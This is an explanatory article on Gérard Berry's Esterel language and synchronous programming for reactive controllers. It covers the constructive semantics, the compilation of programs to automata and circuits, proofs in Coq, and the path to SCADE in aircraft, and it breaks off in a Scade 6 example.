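# Gérard Berry's Esterel language and synchronous programming for reliable reactive systems

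## How Esterel began: programming machines that must react on time, 1982 to 1989

Esterel is a programming language for controllers, the software and circuits that must respond on time to run brakes, engines, robots and other equipment. The French computer scientist Gérard Berry and a few colleagues began it in 1982 at Sophia-Antipolis, near Nice, in a laboratory of the École des Mines where computer scientists worked alongside control engineers. Until then Berry had studied the mathematics of programming, especially the lambda calculus, a formal theory of functions. He later took Esterel into industry, held a chair at the Collège de France and won the CNRS Gold Medal, which Communications of the ACM describes as the most prestigious research honour in France.

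### Systems that cannot set their own pace

Berry (2000), in *The Esterel v5 Language Primer*, classifies computer systems by what controls their timing. A transformational system, such as a compiler or a payroll program, reads its inputs, computes a result and stops. An interactive system runs continuously but serves its users when it can, so an operating system under load makes them wait. A reactive system also runs continuously, but at a pace set by its surroundings. For example, a flight computer must keep up with its aircraft. Large installations usually combine all three types, as a bank does with its payroll programs, customer database and cash machines.

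Reactive systems nearly always do several things at once. Even a digital watch keeps the time, runs a stopwatch and checks an alarm in parallel. Reactive systems should also be deterministic, so that the same sequence of inputs always produces the same sequence of outputs. On a shared Unix machine, the same commands can give different results on different days because of what other users are doing. Berry regards that as normal for an interactive system, but it would be unacceptable in an aeroplane.

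Determinism makes a program easier to test. Engineers test a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. If the program is deterministic, they can replay a failure until they understand it; otherwise, the failure may not recur when they look for it. But testing covers only the input sequences that somebody tried. A controller with ten on/off inputs can receive 1,024 input combinations at each step, so there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible sequences over ten steps.

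Formal verification means proving, usually by computer, that a program satisfies a stated property in every possible execution. Boussinot and de Simone's *The ESTEREL Language* gives the example of a lift that must never travel with its door open. Because such a proof is about what a program does, it needs a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of the behavior of every program in the language.

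### The robot car

Esterel grew out of a robot car competition organised by the magazine *Micro Systèmes*, in which each car had to drive itself round an unfamiliar circuit. Jean-Paul Marmorat and Jean-Paul Rigault, two researchers at the laboratory, were building a car for it in 1982. Berry told the story to Schafer (2014) in *Entre recherche et industrie, langages et inter-section des sciences*. The car had disc brakes, strong acceleration and elaborate algorithms for cutting corners, but the track turned out to be mostly straight. Some teenagers won with an analogue car that ran at constant speed, while the researchers' car came second with a soft tuning and left the road with a hard one.

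The builders had noticed that existing languages gave them no good way to write the controls. The car had to do one thing until it had covered a certain distance, another until a wheel had turned so many times, and another for a few seconds, and it had to drop any of these at once if something more urgent happened. Programming languages had, at best, a special instruction for waiting a number of seconds. Marmorat and Rigault drafted a small language in which the repetition of any event could serve as a unit of time, so a program would count metres or wheel turns exactly as it counted seconds.

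Berry calls this multiform time, and illustrates it with a school problem. You are driving at 100 km/h when you see an obstacle 50 metres ahead. Your reflexes take a tenth of a second, and your brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. Berry's answer is that your timing constraint is 50 metres. Whether you can meet it is a separate question, one for verification, and in this case you can't, because the car needs about 80 metres to stop. Halbwachs (1993), in *Synchronous Programming of Reactive Systems*, makes the same point with a train that must stop within 10 seconds or within 100 metres. A language that gives physical time a special role needs different constructions for these two constraints. With multiform time, both have the same form, since the train must stop before the tenth "second" event or before the hundredth "metre" event.

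Berry's role at first was to make mathematical sense of the draft. Sabine Moisan, who worked on it with him, came up with the name. The Estérel is a range of red hills between Cannes and Saint-Raphaël, and the last syllables of their name sound a little like *temps réel*, French for real time.

### Assuming an infinitely fast computer

The group's other idea, which took longer to win acceptance, was to write programs as if the computer took no time at all. Under this synchronous hypothesis, each reaction is instantaneous, so outputs occur in the same instant as the inputs that cause them. An instant is one step of the program, in which it reads its inputs and produces its outputs, and nothing happens between instants.

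The assumption that a program reacts in zero time was plainly false for a 1982 microprocessor, and people told Berry so. As he recalled to Communications of the ACM, he replied that a computer only has to be as fast as the process it controls. Control engineers had long made the same idealisation. When they write x(t) = y(t) + z(t), the equation has no term for how long the addition takes. Another example is a speedometer that counts the centimetres covered in each second and reports the count when the second ends. If the model of the program included a delay between the end of the second and the report, the number would no longer be exactly the speed, and every later calculation that used it would contain a small error that depended on the processor.

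After writing the program, engineers must still check by measurement or analysis that the assumption holds on the real machine. Suppose a controller starts a reaction every 10 milliseconds. If its slowest possible reaction takes 3 milliseconds, each reaction finishes well before the next one is due, and the program behaves as it would if reactions took no time. Inputs that arrive during those 3 milliseconds wait for the next reaction, so no input changes halfway through a reaction. If some rare combination of inputs needed 12 milliseconds, the assumption would fail, even if the average reaction took only 2. The engineers would then have to improve the code, buy a faster processor or lengthen the cycle.

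A program that passes this check may still respond too late for the equipment if the 10-millisecond cycle is too long. An event that just misses one reading of the inputs waits almost 10 milliseconds for the next, and the response may take 3 more, so the equipment must tolerate a delay of about 13 milliseconds. Berry (2006), in *Synchronous Programming Techniques for Embedded Systems*, compares the situation to an opera singer in a room small enough that everyone hears her at once, even though sound travels at a finite speed. The engineer uses the worst-case execution time to judge whether the program reacts fast enough for the same approximation to hold. That time is hard to determine on modern processors, because their caches and pipelines make the duration of an instruction depend on what ran before it. Berry concedes this in the primer, adding that hand-written assembly code has the same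 problem.

### What goes wrong with threads

Programmers usually make a program do several things at once by splitting it into threads or tasks, which an operating system runs in turns. The result can depend on when the system switches between them. Suppose a shared variable X starts at 0, one thread executes X := X + 1, and another executes X := 1. X ends at 1 if the addition runs first and at 2 if it runs last. The inputs are the same in both cases, and a test that runs one order gives no information about the other. Esterel forbids this program because when one parallel branch writes a variable, no other branch may read or write it. Branches communicate through signals instead.

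Languages with built-in concurrency did not escape the problem. Halbwachs gives an example in Ada, which the designers of real-time systems were meant to use. A task waits 60 seconds, sends MINUTE to a second task, and repeats. But the message passes only when both tasks are ready to meet, and Ada leaves the moment of the meeting open. Successive minutes are therefore *at least* 60 seconds apart. If each round loses a tenth of a second, the clock is 144 seconds slow after 1,440 rounds, roughly a day. A third task that also needs MINUTE must get its own message, at a different time. The Esterel version is

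```
every 60 SECOND do emit MINUTE end
```

and here MINUTE occurs in the same instant as the sixtieth SECOND, for every part of the program that listens to it.

Berry objects to using asynchronous tools for controllers, where they forced engineers to choose between concurrency and determinism. Asynchronous programming can still make sense elsewhere, such as on the internet, where delays are unpredictable. Berry himself says in the primer that reactive languages are largely unsuited to interactive systems.

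### ABRO, a program in four lines

Esterel's unit of communication is the signal. In each instant a signal is either present or absent, and all parts of the program see the same status, much as every radio tuned to a station receives the same broadcast. A signal may also carry a value, such as a speed. The standard first example uses signals without values. It has three inputs, A, B and R, and one output, O. The program must emit O as soon as both A and B have occurred, and start afresh whenever R occurs. Apart from the declarations of its signals, the whole program is

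```
loop
  [ await A || await B ];
  emit O
each R
```

The statement `await A` pauses until a later instant in which A is present. The two bars `||` run their branches in parallel. Both branches start in the same instant and read the inputs of every instant that follows, and the parallel statement ends in the same instant as the slower branch. The semicolon runs statements in sequence, and moving from one to the next takes no time. So `emit O` runs in the same instant that the last of A and B arrives, which takes "as soon as" literally. The enclosing `loop ... each R` provides preemption. When R occurs, the loop kills its body, whatever point the body has reached, and restarts it at once.

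Six instants show these rules at work:

| Instant | Inputs present | Output | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | Both waits begin. |
| 2 | A | none | The wait for A ends; the wait for B goes on. |
| 3 | B | O | The wait for B ends, so the parallel statement ends and O follows at once. |
| 4 | R | none | The body restarts and both waits begin again. |
| 5 | A | none | The wait for A ends; the wait for B goes on. |
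| 6 | B and R | none | R kills the body before it can react to B, then restarts it. |

In the sixth instant, R prevents the program from emitting O, even though A has already come and B has just arrived. This form of preemption is strong, so the body does not run in the instant when it is preempted. The B of that instant does not count towards the next round either, because a fresh `await B` responds only to a B in a later instant. The program therefore needs a new A and a new B after instant 6.

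The English specification left this case open, and a programmer may prefer the other answer. Esterel also has weak preemption, which lets the body run one last time before it stops. With weak preemption, the program would emit O in instant 6 and then restart. The programmer sets priorities by choosing which preemption statements to use and how to nest them, since an outer preemption overrides whatever is inside it. Task-based systems commonly use numerical priorities specified outside the program text.

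### Lustre and Signal

Two other French groups reached the synchronous hypothesis at about the same time. Paul Caspi and Nicolas Halbwachs designed Lustre in Grenoble, and Albert Benveniste and Paul Le Guernic designed Signal in Rennes. According to Halbwachs, the groups reached the hypothesis quite independently. They soon saw that they shared a model and began to cooperate. Berry told Schafer that the rest of the world largely ignored them.

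Esterel programs consist of commands: wait for this, then do that. Lustre programs consist of equations over streams of values, with one value per instant. A counter of events shows the difference. In Esterel one may write

```
var n := 0 : integer in
  every EVENT do
    n := n + 1;
    emit COUNT(n)
  end
end
```

and in Lustre

```
count = 0 -> if event then pre(count) + 1 else pre(count);
```

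`pre(count)` is the value of the stream one instant earlier, and the arrow sets the value for the first instant, which has no earlier one. If the event occurs in the second and fourth instants, the Lustre stream is 0, 1, 1, 2. The Esterel program emits COUNT with value 1 in the second instant and 2 in the fourth, and does not emit it in the other instants. The Lustre line is a mathematical equation, so a programmer can replace `count` with its definition anywhere, or write a set of equations in any order, without changing the program's meaning.

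Halbwachs, Caspi and colleagues (1991), in *The Synchronous Data Flow Programming Language LUSTRE*, chose the data-flow style because control engineers already described their systems with block diagrams and equations. The equations of a digital filter can be written in Lustre almost symbol for symbol. Sequencing is harder to express. To write ABRO in Lustre, one would define a stream that records whether A has occurred since the last R, define another for B, and combine them. In Esterel, the position the program has reached holds that information. Signal also uses equations but treats them as relations between streams, and its compiler uses them to determine the instants at which each stream has a value. As late as 2000, Berry saw no fully satisfactory way to unite the two styles, though he hoped for one. SCADE, the industrial tool built on Lustre, later incorporated much of Esterel.

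### Compiling to automata, and the state explosion

Berry and Cosserat published Esterel together with its formal definition in *The Esterel synchronous programming language and its mathematical semantics* (1984). Berry had first tried to define the language with existing theories of communicating processes, but they fitted it badly. Structural operational semantics, a method that the British computer scientist Gordon Plotkin had recently set out, worked better. Its rules for Esterel describe how a program P, given certain inputs, produces certain outputs and leaves a program P′ to run in the next instant. For example, if only A is present in an instant, `[ await A || await B ]; emit O` leaves, in effect, `await B; emit O`.

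The group also based its compiler on those rules. The compiler applies them to the source program for every possible combination of inputs and collects the leftover programs. It then does the same to each leftover program until no new ones appear. This always ends, because an Esterel program has only finitely many different leftovers. Each becomes a state of a finite automaton, a machine that in every instant moves from one state to another according to its inputs. The parallel branches and the signals between them do not appear in the automaton, because the compiler has already worked out their combined effect. Each move runs a short stretch of sequential code without loops, so engineers can bound its longest running time and use that bound to check the synchronous hypothesis. Halbwachs, Caspi and their colleagues credit Esterel with this technique, which they adopted for Lustre.

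The problem is the number of states. Leaving aside start-up, ABRO has four: neither signal has come, only A has, only B has, or both have. Adding a third signal, C, takes one more `await` in the source but doubles the states to eight, because the automaton needs a separate state for each combination of signals that have arrived. Waiting for n signals takes n short statements and about 2^n states, so ten signals need 1,024 states and twenty need more than a million. This state explosion is also why engineers could not simply draw the automaton by hand. Berry counts eight mentions of R in the diagram for plain ABRO, against one in the Esterel text, and every extra copy is another chance of error when the specification changes.

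Laurent Cosserat wrote a prototype compiler, and in 1985 and 1986 Philippe Couronné and Berry rewrote it as Esterel V2, which academic and industrial users soon applied to real problems. V2 stored each state as the full text of the program still to be executed, so it quickly ran out of memory. Georges Gonthier, then a doctoral student, found that a small set of bits could identify each state. His algorithms became the basis of Esterel V3, which the group wrote in 1987 and 1988, and Berry reports that efficiency improved by orders of magnitude. Boussinot and de Simone report that V3 compiled the 41-state control program of a digital wristwatch in about four seconds on a Sun workstation.

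V3 was good enough for two French software companies to turn it into a commercial product, whose users included the aircraft maker Dassault and the electronics group Thomson. But Gonthier had reduced the resources each state required, not the number of states, and Dassault's problems were larger than the laboratory's. V3 handled small and medium programs well, but large ones produced too many states. The remedy at the time was to split a program into several automata and run them one after another within each instant. The compiler could do this automatically only when the same order worked in every instant, as it did for the watch, where the buttons ran first, then timekeeping, then the display. For a car's anti-lock brakes, programmers had to split the program by hand. Esterel compilers could avoid listing the states only after 1989, when Berry began to translate the language into circuits.

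## Giving every program one meaning: circuits and the constructive semantics, from 1989

If reactions take no time, a program can test a signal and emit it in the same instant, and the result of the test can decide whether the emission happens. This makes it possible to write contradictions. The shortest is

```
present S else emit S end
```

where S is an output that nothing else in the program emits. If S is absent, the program runs the `else` branch and emits S, so S is present. If S is present, the program skips that branch, so nothing emits S and it is absent. Neither status is consistent.

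Changing one word gives the opposite problem:

```
present S then emit S end
```

The program emits S if S is present and doesn't emit it if S is absent, so both statuses are consistent. The text gives no reason to prefer one, so the program is not deterministic.

The third example looks harmless:

```
present S then emit S else emit S end
```

Both branches emit S, so the only consistent status for S is present. Esterel still rejects this program, partly because of how programmers read a test and partly because of how electricity behaves in a circuit.

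Causality problems in real programs are harder to spot because they can involve several signals. Suppose one parallel branch emits T if S is present, and another emits S if T is absent. Each branch is reasonable alone, and different people may have written them, but together they form the same contradiction as the first example.

### Why one solution is not enough

The obvious remedy is to require exactly one solution. *The Constructive Semantics of Pure Esterel* (Berry, 2002) starts from a coherence law: a signal is present in an instant if and only if the program executes an `emit` statement for it in that instant. Input signals are the exception, because their status is set from outside the program. A program is logically correct if, for every input, exactly one assignment of statuses to its signals obeys the law. The first example above has no such assignment and the second has two, so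 neither is logically correct. The third has exactly one, so it is logically correct.

Berry found this rule insufficient for two reasons. One is cost. Working out a program's reaction to a single input under this rule is an NP-complete problem, and the direct method tries every combination of statuses, of which thirty signals have more than a billion. His main reason, though, was that the rule accepts programs whose behavior no programmer would expect, such as this one:

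```
  present S then emit S end
||
  present S then
    present T else emit T end
  end
```

The first branch is the example with two solutions. The second runs the example with no solution, but only if S is present. If S were present, no status of T would be consistent, so S must be absent, and T is then absent too. The combined program is logically correct even though both examples are defective on their own, but S is absent only because of a contradiction in code that never runs.

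The rule also lets information flow backwards through a sequence. In `present S then nothing end; emit S`, the only consistent status of S is present, but that status depends on the `emit` that follows the test. Berry argues that the order of statements is one of cause and effect, even though they all execute in the same instant. A programmer who writes `present S then p end` means that the program first determines S and then runs p, so S should not depend on what p might do.

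### Deriving each status from known facts

The constructive semantics replaces guessing and checking with derivation. For one instant, it amounts to this procedure:

1. Take the status of each input from the environment, and mark every output and local signal unknown.
2. Run the program as far as the known facts allow. A test of a known signal continues into the matching branch, and a test of an unknown signal blocks.
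3. Mark a signal present if the program must emit it, because execution has definitely reached an `emit` for it.
4. Mark a signal absent if the program cannot emit it, because the known facts have closed every path to an `emit` for it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until nothing changes. If an output is still unknown, or a local signal in a part of the program that is running, reject the program.

Two functions, Must and Can, define steps 3 and 4 for each kind of statement. They differ most when a statement tests a signal whose status is unknown. Must then returns nothing, because neither branch has definitely started, while Can returns everything that either branch could emit. Both functions also track how a statement can end. In `pause; emit S`, for example, the `pause` lasts until the next instant, so the program cannot emit S in the current instant.

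The procedure never retracts a fact, and each round either settles at least one signal or is the last. Since a signal can't be both one the program must emit and one it cannot emit, the result is unique. Every program that passes is therefore also logically correct. According to Berry, the computation needed to check one input grows roughly linearly with the size of the program, and quadratically in rare cases.

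Here is a program that passes, with input I, output O and local signals S and T:

```
signal S, T in
  present I then emit S end
||
  present S else emit T end
||
  present T then emit O end
end
```

When I is present, the procedure goes as follows:

| Round | Known fact | What follows | New status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I is present | The first branch must run `emit S`. | S present |
| 2 | S is present | The second branch cannot reach `emit T`. | T absent |
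| 3 | T is absent | The third branch cannot reach `emit O`. | O absent |

When I is absent, the same steps make S absent, T present and O present.

In `present S then emit S else emit S end`, S starts as unknown, so the test blocks. The program has not definitely reached either `emit S`, so the procedure can't conclude that it must emit S. Both are still possible, so the procedure can't conclude that it cannot emit S either. Since nothing changes in the first round, the procedure rejects the program. The first two examples get stuck in the same way, although one had too few solutions and the other too many.

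Berry considered an extra rule that S is present if both branches must emit it. He agreed that the rule would keep programs deterministic, but he rejected it because it runs the branches speculatively, before the result of the test is known. His other objection to the program comes from circuits.

### Turning programs into circuits

The circuits came before the constructive semantics. In 1989 or 1990, Berry was talking with Jean Vuillemin and Patrice Bertin at the Paris research laboratory of the computer maker Digital Equipment. Vuillemin's group had built Perle0, a board of programmable chips that could be wired as different circuits. Rieg and Berry (2022) recount in *Towards Coq-verified Esterel Semantics and Compiling* that Berry realised clocked circuits worked much as synchronous programs do. Electricity travels through all the wires at once, yet the result is deterministic and arrives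 within a predictable time. A program's zero-time reaction becomes a reaction in one clock cycle of the circuit.

The translation follows the structure of the program text. Each place where the program can pause becomes a register, a one-bit memory that holds 1 while the program is waiting there. All other statements become logic gates. The subcircuit for a statement has a wire that starts it, another that resumes it after a pause, and output wires that indicate whether it has finished or paused. To build a sequence, the translator connects the "finished" wire of the first statement to the "start" wire of the second. A signal is also a wire, and any `emit` statement for that signal can set it to 1.

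Berry (1991), in *A Hardware Implementation of Pure Esterel*, reports that the circuit grows only in proportion to the program, which avoids the state explosion. The version of ABRO that waits for twenty signals has an automaton with more than a million states, but its circuit needs only about twenty registers, one for each `await`. Those registers can still hold more than a million combinations of bits, but the compiler never has to list them, because the gates compute each new combination from the previous one. The later V5 compiler also produces C code that simulates the circuit, so the circuit can also run as software. This code doesn't explode in size, but it is usually slower than an automaton, because it works through the gates in every reaction, while an automaton runs only the code for one move.

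Berry ran the first circuits on Perle0, including the core of a local network protocol. The translation covered only Pure Esterel, the part of the language whose signals carry no values, and it was correct only for programs that met some restrictive conditions. Loops caused one of the difficulties:

```
loop
  signal S in
    present S then emit O end;
    pause;
    emit S
  end
end
```

In the second instant, the program emits S, finishes the body of the loop and immediately starts it again with a new S. This new S is absent, so the program should not emit O. But a circuit with a single wire for S would carry the 1 from the previous iteration into the new test and wrongly emit O. Berry called this problem schizophrenia and later fixed it by duplicating some of the gates. At worst, the circuit can then grow with the square of the program's size, though Rieg and Berry report that growth is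 close to linear for most useful programs.

### Circuits that settle whatever their delays

If two signals depend on each other within an instant, their wires form a loop with no register in it. Circuit designers usually forbid such loops, Lustre forbids the corresponding loops of equations, and the Esterel V4 compiler also forbade them. Its users objected, because they naturally wrote programs whose loops did no harm. In Berry's words, "Users ask us to control feedback, not to restrict it." He gives an example like this:

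```
present I then
  present T then emit S end
else
  present S then emit T end
end
```

S and T depend on each other, but never for the same input. The circuit's equations are S = I AND T and T = (NOT I) AND S. If I is 1, the second gate has an input of 0, so T is 0 whatever S is, and then S is 0 as well. If I is 0, the first gate has an input of 0, so S is 0 whatever T is, and then T is 0 as well.

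The third example from the beginning of the section becomes S = S or not S. In ordinary logic the only solution is S = 1, but a physical circuit may never reach it. The output of the OR gate feeds back to its two inputs, directly to one and through an inverter to the other. Berry leaves it to the reader to find delays for which the circuit never settles. One answer is to let a change in S take 1 nanosecond to come round through the inverter and 2 nanoseconds by the direct wire. If S was 0 beforehand, this happens:

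| Nanosecond | Input from direct wire | Input from inverter | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3rd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4th | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows then repeat forever. If the direct wire takes 1 nanosecond and the inverter path takes 2, S rises to 1 and stays there. So whether this circuit works depends on its delays, which vary with manufacture and layout.

Berry guessed that constructive circuits are exactly the ones that avoid this, and Tom Shiple proved it, building on a model of delays by Janusz Brzozowski and Carl-Johan Seger. The theorem is that, for a given input and given register contents, a circuit is constructive if and only if every wire settles at 0 or 1 whatever the gate and wire delays. The settled values are those the constructive procedure derives.

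The theorem assumes that the input stays fixed while the circuit settles. Each gate has a finite delay and changes its output only in response to its inputs. Once those inputs have been steady for that long, the output is correct. A shorter pulse may or may not get through. The voltages are idealised, and the clock must wait until the circuit has settled. Berry's draft extends the result from circuits to Pure Esterel programs with a second theorem, that a program is constructive exactly when its circuit is. This theorem covers programs in which a simple check of the text shows that no loop body can finish in the instant it starts. Berry only sketches how to extend it to other programs.

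The correspondence holds because a 1 spreads through the gates as Must does in the procedure, and a 0 spreads as "cannot" does. An OR gate outputs 1 as soon as one input is known to be 1, but the output of "S or not S" stays undetermined until S is known.

The V5 compiler has to check a program for all inputs and all the states it can reach. If the program's circuit has no loops, it passes at once. Otherwise the compiler uses binary decision diagrams, a compact way of representing logical functions, to examine all the cases without listing them. If the circuit passes, the compiler replaces it with an equivalent one that has no loops. According to Berry, V5 handled cyclic programs of industrial size and accepted everything that V3 and V4 had accepted.

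### What the Coq proofs cover

Berry circulated his book as a draft and never published it, because it lacked proofs. Two early releases had subtle errors in the semantic rules. Delphine Terrasse found one when she tried to prove the circuit translation correct in Coq, a proof assistant in which a small program checks every step of a formal proof. Berry left for industry in 2001. After returning to research in 2012, he took up the idea of proving everything in Coq, and Lionel Rieg did most of the work.

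Rieg and Berry treat four definitions of Esterel's core, each closer to a circuit than the one before:

| Semantics | How it defines a reaction | Result proved in Coq |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Any statuses that obey the coherence law | Starting point |
| Constructive | Must and Can decide each status, and the program text shrinks to what is left to run | Refines the logical semantics: every constructive reaction is also a logical one |
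| Constructive state | The text stays fixed, and markers show where it has paused | Equivalent to the constructive semantics |
| Microstep | Information moves through the program in small steps, roughly gate by gate | Refines the state semantics, for programs without loops |

The refinements hold in one direction only. The logical semantics also allows reactions that the constructive semantics rejects. Microsteps can reproduce every reaction of the state semantics, but if one parallel branch is sound and the other is stuck, they can still run the sound branch, whereas the state semantics allows no reaction at all. Microsteps can also happen in many orders, so Rieg and Berry proved that the order doesn't affect the result, which took 280 cases.

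They found no mistakes in the claims of the draft book, and they produced interpreters for the core language that are proved correct. They did not produce a proved compiler, because the translation from microsteps to circuits, which is central to the V5 compiler and the commercial V7, is still unproved. Circuits are general graphs, and these are awkward to handle in Coq. The microstep proofs also omit loops, because of schizophrenia, and none of the proofs covers signals or variables that carry data. Rieg and Berry expect data to be easy. Loops are a more serious gap, since nearly every controller runs in a loop.

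### Objections and alternatives

For programmers, the usual complaint is that causality errors are hard to avoid. Even the constructive rule can surprise them. The following program is acceptable:

```
signal READY in
  emit READY;
  present DONE then
    present READY then pause end;
    emit DONE
  end
end
```

The program must emit READY, so READY is present. If the program entered the test of DONE, it would then pause before reaching `emit DONE`. So it cannot emit DONE in this instant, and DONE is absent. Now suppose a programmer moves `emit READY` one line down, to just inside the test of DONE. This hardly seems to change the meaning, and the only consistent answer is still that DONE is absent. But the program no longer definitely emits READY, so the procedure can't rule out `emit DONE` and rejects the program.

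Berry acknowledges that many users suffered from the earlier compilers, which rejected even the first version. V5 accepts more programs, and its debugger shows in red the tests where execution is stuck and the signals still unknown. Rieg and Berry compare this with asynchronous programs, which can deadlock in operation in ways that are hard to detect or reproduce. A synchronous compiler can find every potential deadlock before the program runs if programmers accept mild restrictions. This is an advantage in an aircraft, but the programmer still has to find a version the compiler accepts.

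Some later languages relax the rule instead. Reinhard von Hanxleden and colleagues built SCL and SCCharts on what they call sequential constructiveness, which gives up the principle of one status per instant. A variable can take several values in turn within an instant, as long as the program fixes the order. A programmer can write "if not done, then set done to true", as in C or Java, because the test comes before the assignment. In Esterel this is the contradictory first example. Parallel branches still have to follow a fixed protocol in which writes come before reads. The languages stay deterministic and suit ordinary software better.

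Mousavi objects in *Causality in the Semantics of Esterel* that theorists had already solved this problem. Structural operational semantics, the method Berry had used to define Esterel, sometimes needs rules with negative premises, which are conditions that something does not happen. Researchers had long known that such rules can be circular. The first example corresponds to the rule "p emits s if p does not emit s", and the second to "p emits s if p emits s". Researchers had also worked out standard remedies. One is to require exactly one consistent set of conclusions, which matches logical correctness. A stricter one is to require a non-circular proof, for each possible conclusion, that it holds or that it doesn't, which matches constructiveness. Mousavi can therefore use a single set of rules for both semantics, and an existing theorem shows that any program that passes the stricter test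 also passes the looser one.

Mousavi demonstrates the match on the standard examples, for a part of Esterel without loops, exceptions or the passage of time, and leaves a rigorous comparison to future work. The general theory also doesn't make the rules easy to write. Mousavi shows that one natural simplification would reject `present S then emit O end || emit S`, which is plainly acceptable. Still, the result supports Berry's choice more than it undermines it, because a theory developed for other purposes accepts and rejects the same programs among these examples. The theory doesn't cover the connection with electricity, which is Rieg and Berry's stated reason for preferring the constructive semantics to its rivals.

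## From Esterel to SCADE: proofs, certification and use in aircraft, 1990s to 2026

Dassault Aviation, which builds the Rafale fighter, backed Esterel early and tried it on large controllers. *The Synchronous Languages 12 Years Later*, by Benveniste, Caspi and colleagues, mentions the complete control logic of a landing gear and a fuel management system that moves fuel between internal and external tanks. These programs contained harmless loops of signals, which led Berry's group towards the constructive semantics. They were also so big that some methods for shrinking a program never finished when engineers applied them to the whole program. Dassault therefore wanted to compile programs in pieces, a problem that researchers have only partly solved.

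Ledinot (2013), in *Modélisation Synchrone des Logiciels et Systèmes d'Avionique*, a lecture on Dassault's experience, gives a small example of what made such controllers hard to write. Two modes, M1 and M2, each have a button that turns them on or off, and turning one on turns the other off. In an ordinary program, one mode's code has to run first. If M1's code runs first, it can turn M2 off in the same cycle, but M2's code runs too late to turn M1 off. The opposite order has the opposite fault. Programmers have to cut up both pieces and interleave them by hand, and do it again whenever they add a mode. In Esterel, each mode keeps its own text:

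```
signal EXCL in
  loop
    await E1; emit EXCL;
    await [E1 or EXCL]
  end
||
  loop
    await E2; emit EXCL;
    await [E2 or EXCL]
  end
end
```

E1 and E2 are the buttons. When a mode turns on, it emits EXCL, which the other mode receives in the same instant. The compiler works out the order of execution. Ledinot adds that the result must not depend on incidental details such as the compiler version, the positions of boxes on a screen or the alphabetical order of names.

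### Proof by observer

Suppose the engineers want to prove that the two modes are never on together. They can write the property as an observer, a small synchronous program that runs beside the controller, reads its signals and sends nothing back. If the controller emits ON1 whenever M1 is on and ON2 whenever M2 is on, the observer is

```
loop
  present [ON1 and ON2] then emit ALARM end;
  pause
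end
```

The property holds if no sequence of inputs can produce ALARM. Since the observer is an ordinary Esterel program, the compiler can combine it with the controller, and a tool can then search every state the combined program can reach.

The search starts with both modes off, tries every input and immediately finds a fault. If both button presses arrive in the same instant, both modes turn on, because neither was yet waiting for the other's EXCL. The engineers can change the program or, if the hardware makes simultaneous presses impossible, tell the tool to ignore them. With simultaneous presses excluded, the first round finds two new states, one with only M1 on and one with only M2 on. From these, every permitted input leads to a state the tool has already found, so the search stops. None of the three states raises ALARM, which proves the property for input sequences of any length.

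Real controllers have too many states to visit one at a time, so the tool works with whole sets of them. A binary decision diagram represents a set as a chart of yes/no questions about the bits of the state, with identical parts of the chart merged. The set of all 20-bit states except the one whose bits are all 1 has 1,048,575 members, but its diagram needs only 20 questions. The tool computes the diagram of all states one step away from those it has already found, adds them to the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. Berry reports in the primer that Amar Bouali wrote Xeve, an Esterel verifier that uses these diagrams.

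Some diagrams still grow exponentially, notably those for multiplication. Data is another difficulty, because Xeve analyses the program's circuit and not its arithmetic. The circuit may allow the tests `speed > 100` and `speed < 50` to succeed together. Koblenc and Tyszberowicz, in *Behavior-Preserving Abstraction of ESTEREL Programs*, point out that such circuits often break safety properties that the program satisfies. Engineers then have to separate false alarms from real violations.

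### How two in-house tools became SCADE

SCADE, the tool that made synchronous programming common in aircraft, grew out of two companies' in-house tools rather than Esterel. In the 1980s, the teams on two French projects, the Airbus A320, which was the first fly-by-wire airliner, and the N4 series of nuclear power plants, found no suitable tools for writing the safety-critical software they needed. Aerospatiale, later part of Airbus, built a tool called SAO for the aircraft. Merlin Gerin, now part of Schneider Electric, built SAGA for the power plants and based it on Lustre because the company already worked with Lustre's designers. Both tools succeeded, but neither company wanted to maintain its own indefinitely.

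In the mid-1990s the French software company Verilog, working with the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, combined the two in a commercial product, SCADE. *Scade 6*, by Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, describes SCADE's language up to version 5 as essentially Lustre with a graphical editor and a few additions that users had requested. Engineers drew block diagrams, each of which stood for a set of Lustre equations.

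Esterel reached the market separately. Bantégnie and Berry (2002), in *ESTEREL/SCADE*, recall that Éric Bantégnie and Bernard Dion founded Esterel Technologies in November 1999, with Dassault and Thomson-CSF as ready-made customers. Berry and part of his team joined early in 2001. By then SCADE belonged to the Swedish company Telelogic, which had bought Verilog. Berry (2014), in *Esterel et SCADE, de la recherche à l'industrie*, says that SCADE's development and sales had stagnated.

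Esterel Technologies bought SCADE from Telelogic in 2001. Telelogic (2001) announced that it had signed the sale on 30 October, with effect from 1 November, though Berry has given the year as 2002 and as 2003. The price was €1.4 million in cash, plus up to €1.1 million depending on how the product developed.

Airbus used both of the tools that the company now sold. In the buyer's announcement, Esterel Technologies (2001) quoted an Airbus executive as saying that Airbus used SCADE for flight control on the A340-600 and Esterel Studio, the commercial Esterel tool, for the flight warning system of the future A380. By 2006, Berry was listing that warning system among the A380 systems made with SCADE, along with flight control, braking and steering, anti-icing, engine control and the cockpit displays.

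### What Scade 6 took from each language

Lustre suits filters and other continuous control, while Esterel suits controllers that change mode. Colaço and his team worked on a combined language in a prototype compiler from 2000 to 2006, and Esterel Technologies released it as Scade 6 in 2008. Its main parts came from four places:

| Source | What Scade 6 took from it |
|---|---|
| Lustre | Streams, equations, the delay `pre`, and clocks that determine when a stream has a value |
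| Esterel | Control structures, including a way to restart any part of a program from its initial state |
| SyncCharts, Charles André's graphical notation, which the Esterel tools used | State machines nested inside states, with strong and weak transitions |
| Lucid Synchrone, a research language descended from Lustre | The `merge` operator, which joins complementary streams, and methods for checking programs and for compiling state machines into equations |

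Support for arrays came from separate research. The core remained a data-flow language close to Lustre, and the compiler translates every state machine into equations in that core language before it generates code.

Here is a small state machine from Colaço and colleagues, with an equation inside each state:

```
node up_down() returns (o : int32 last = 0)
  automaton
    initial state Up
      o = last 'o + 2;
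      until if o >= 12 resume Down;

    state Down
      o = last 'o - 1;
      until if o = 0 resume Up;
  returns o;
```

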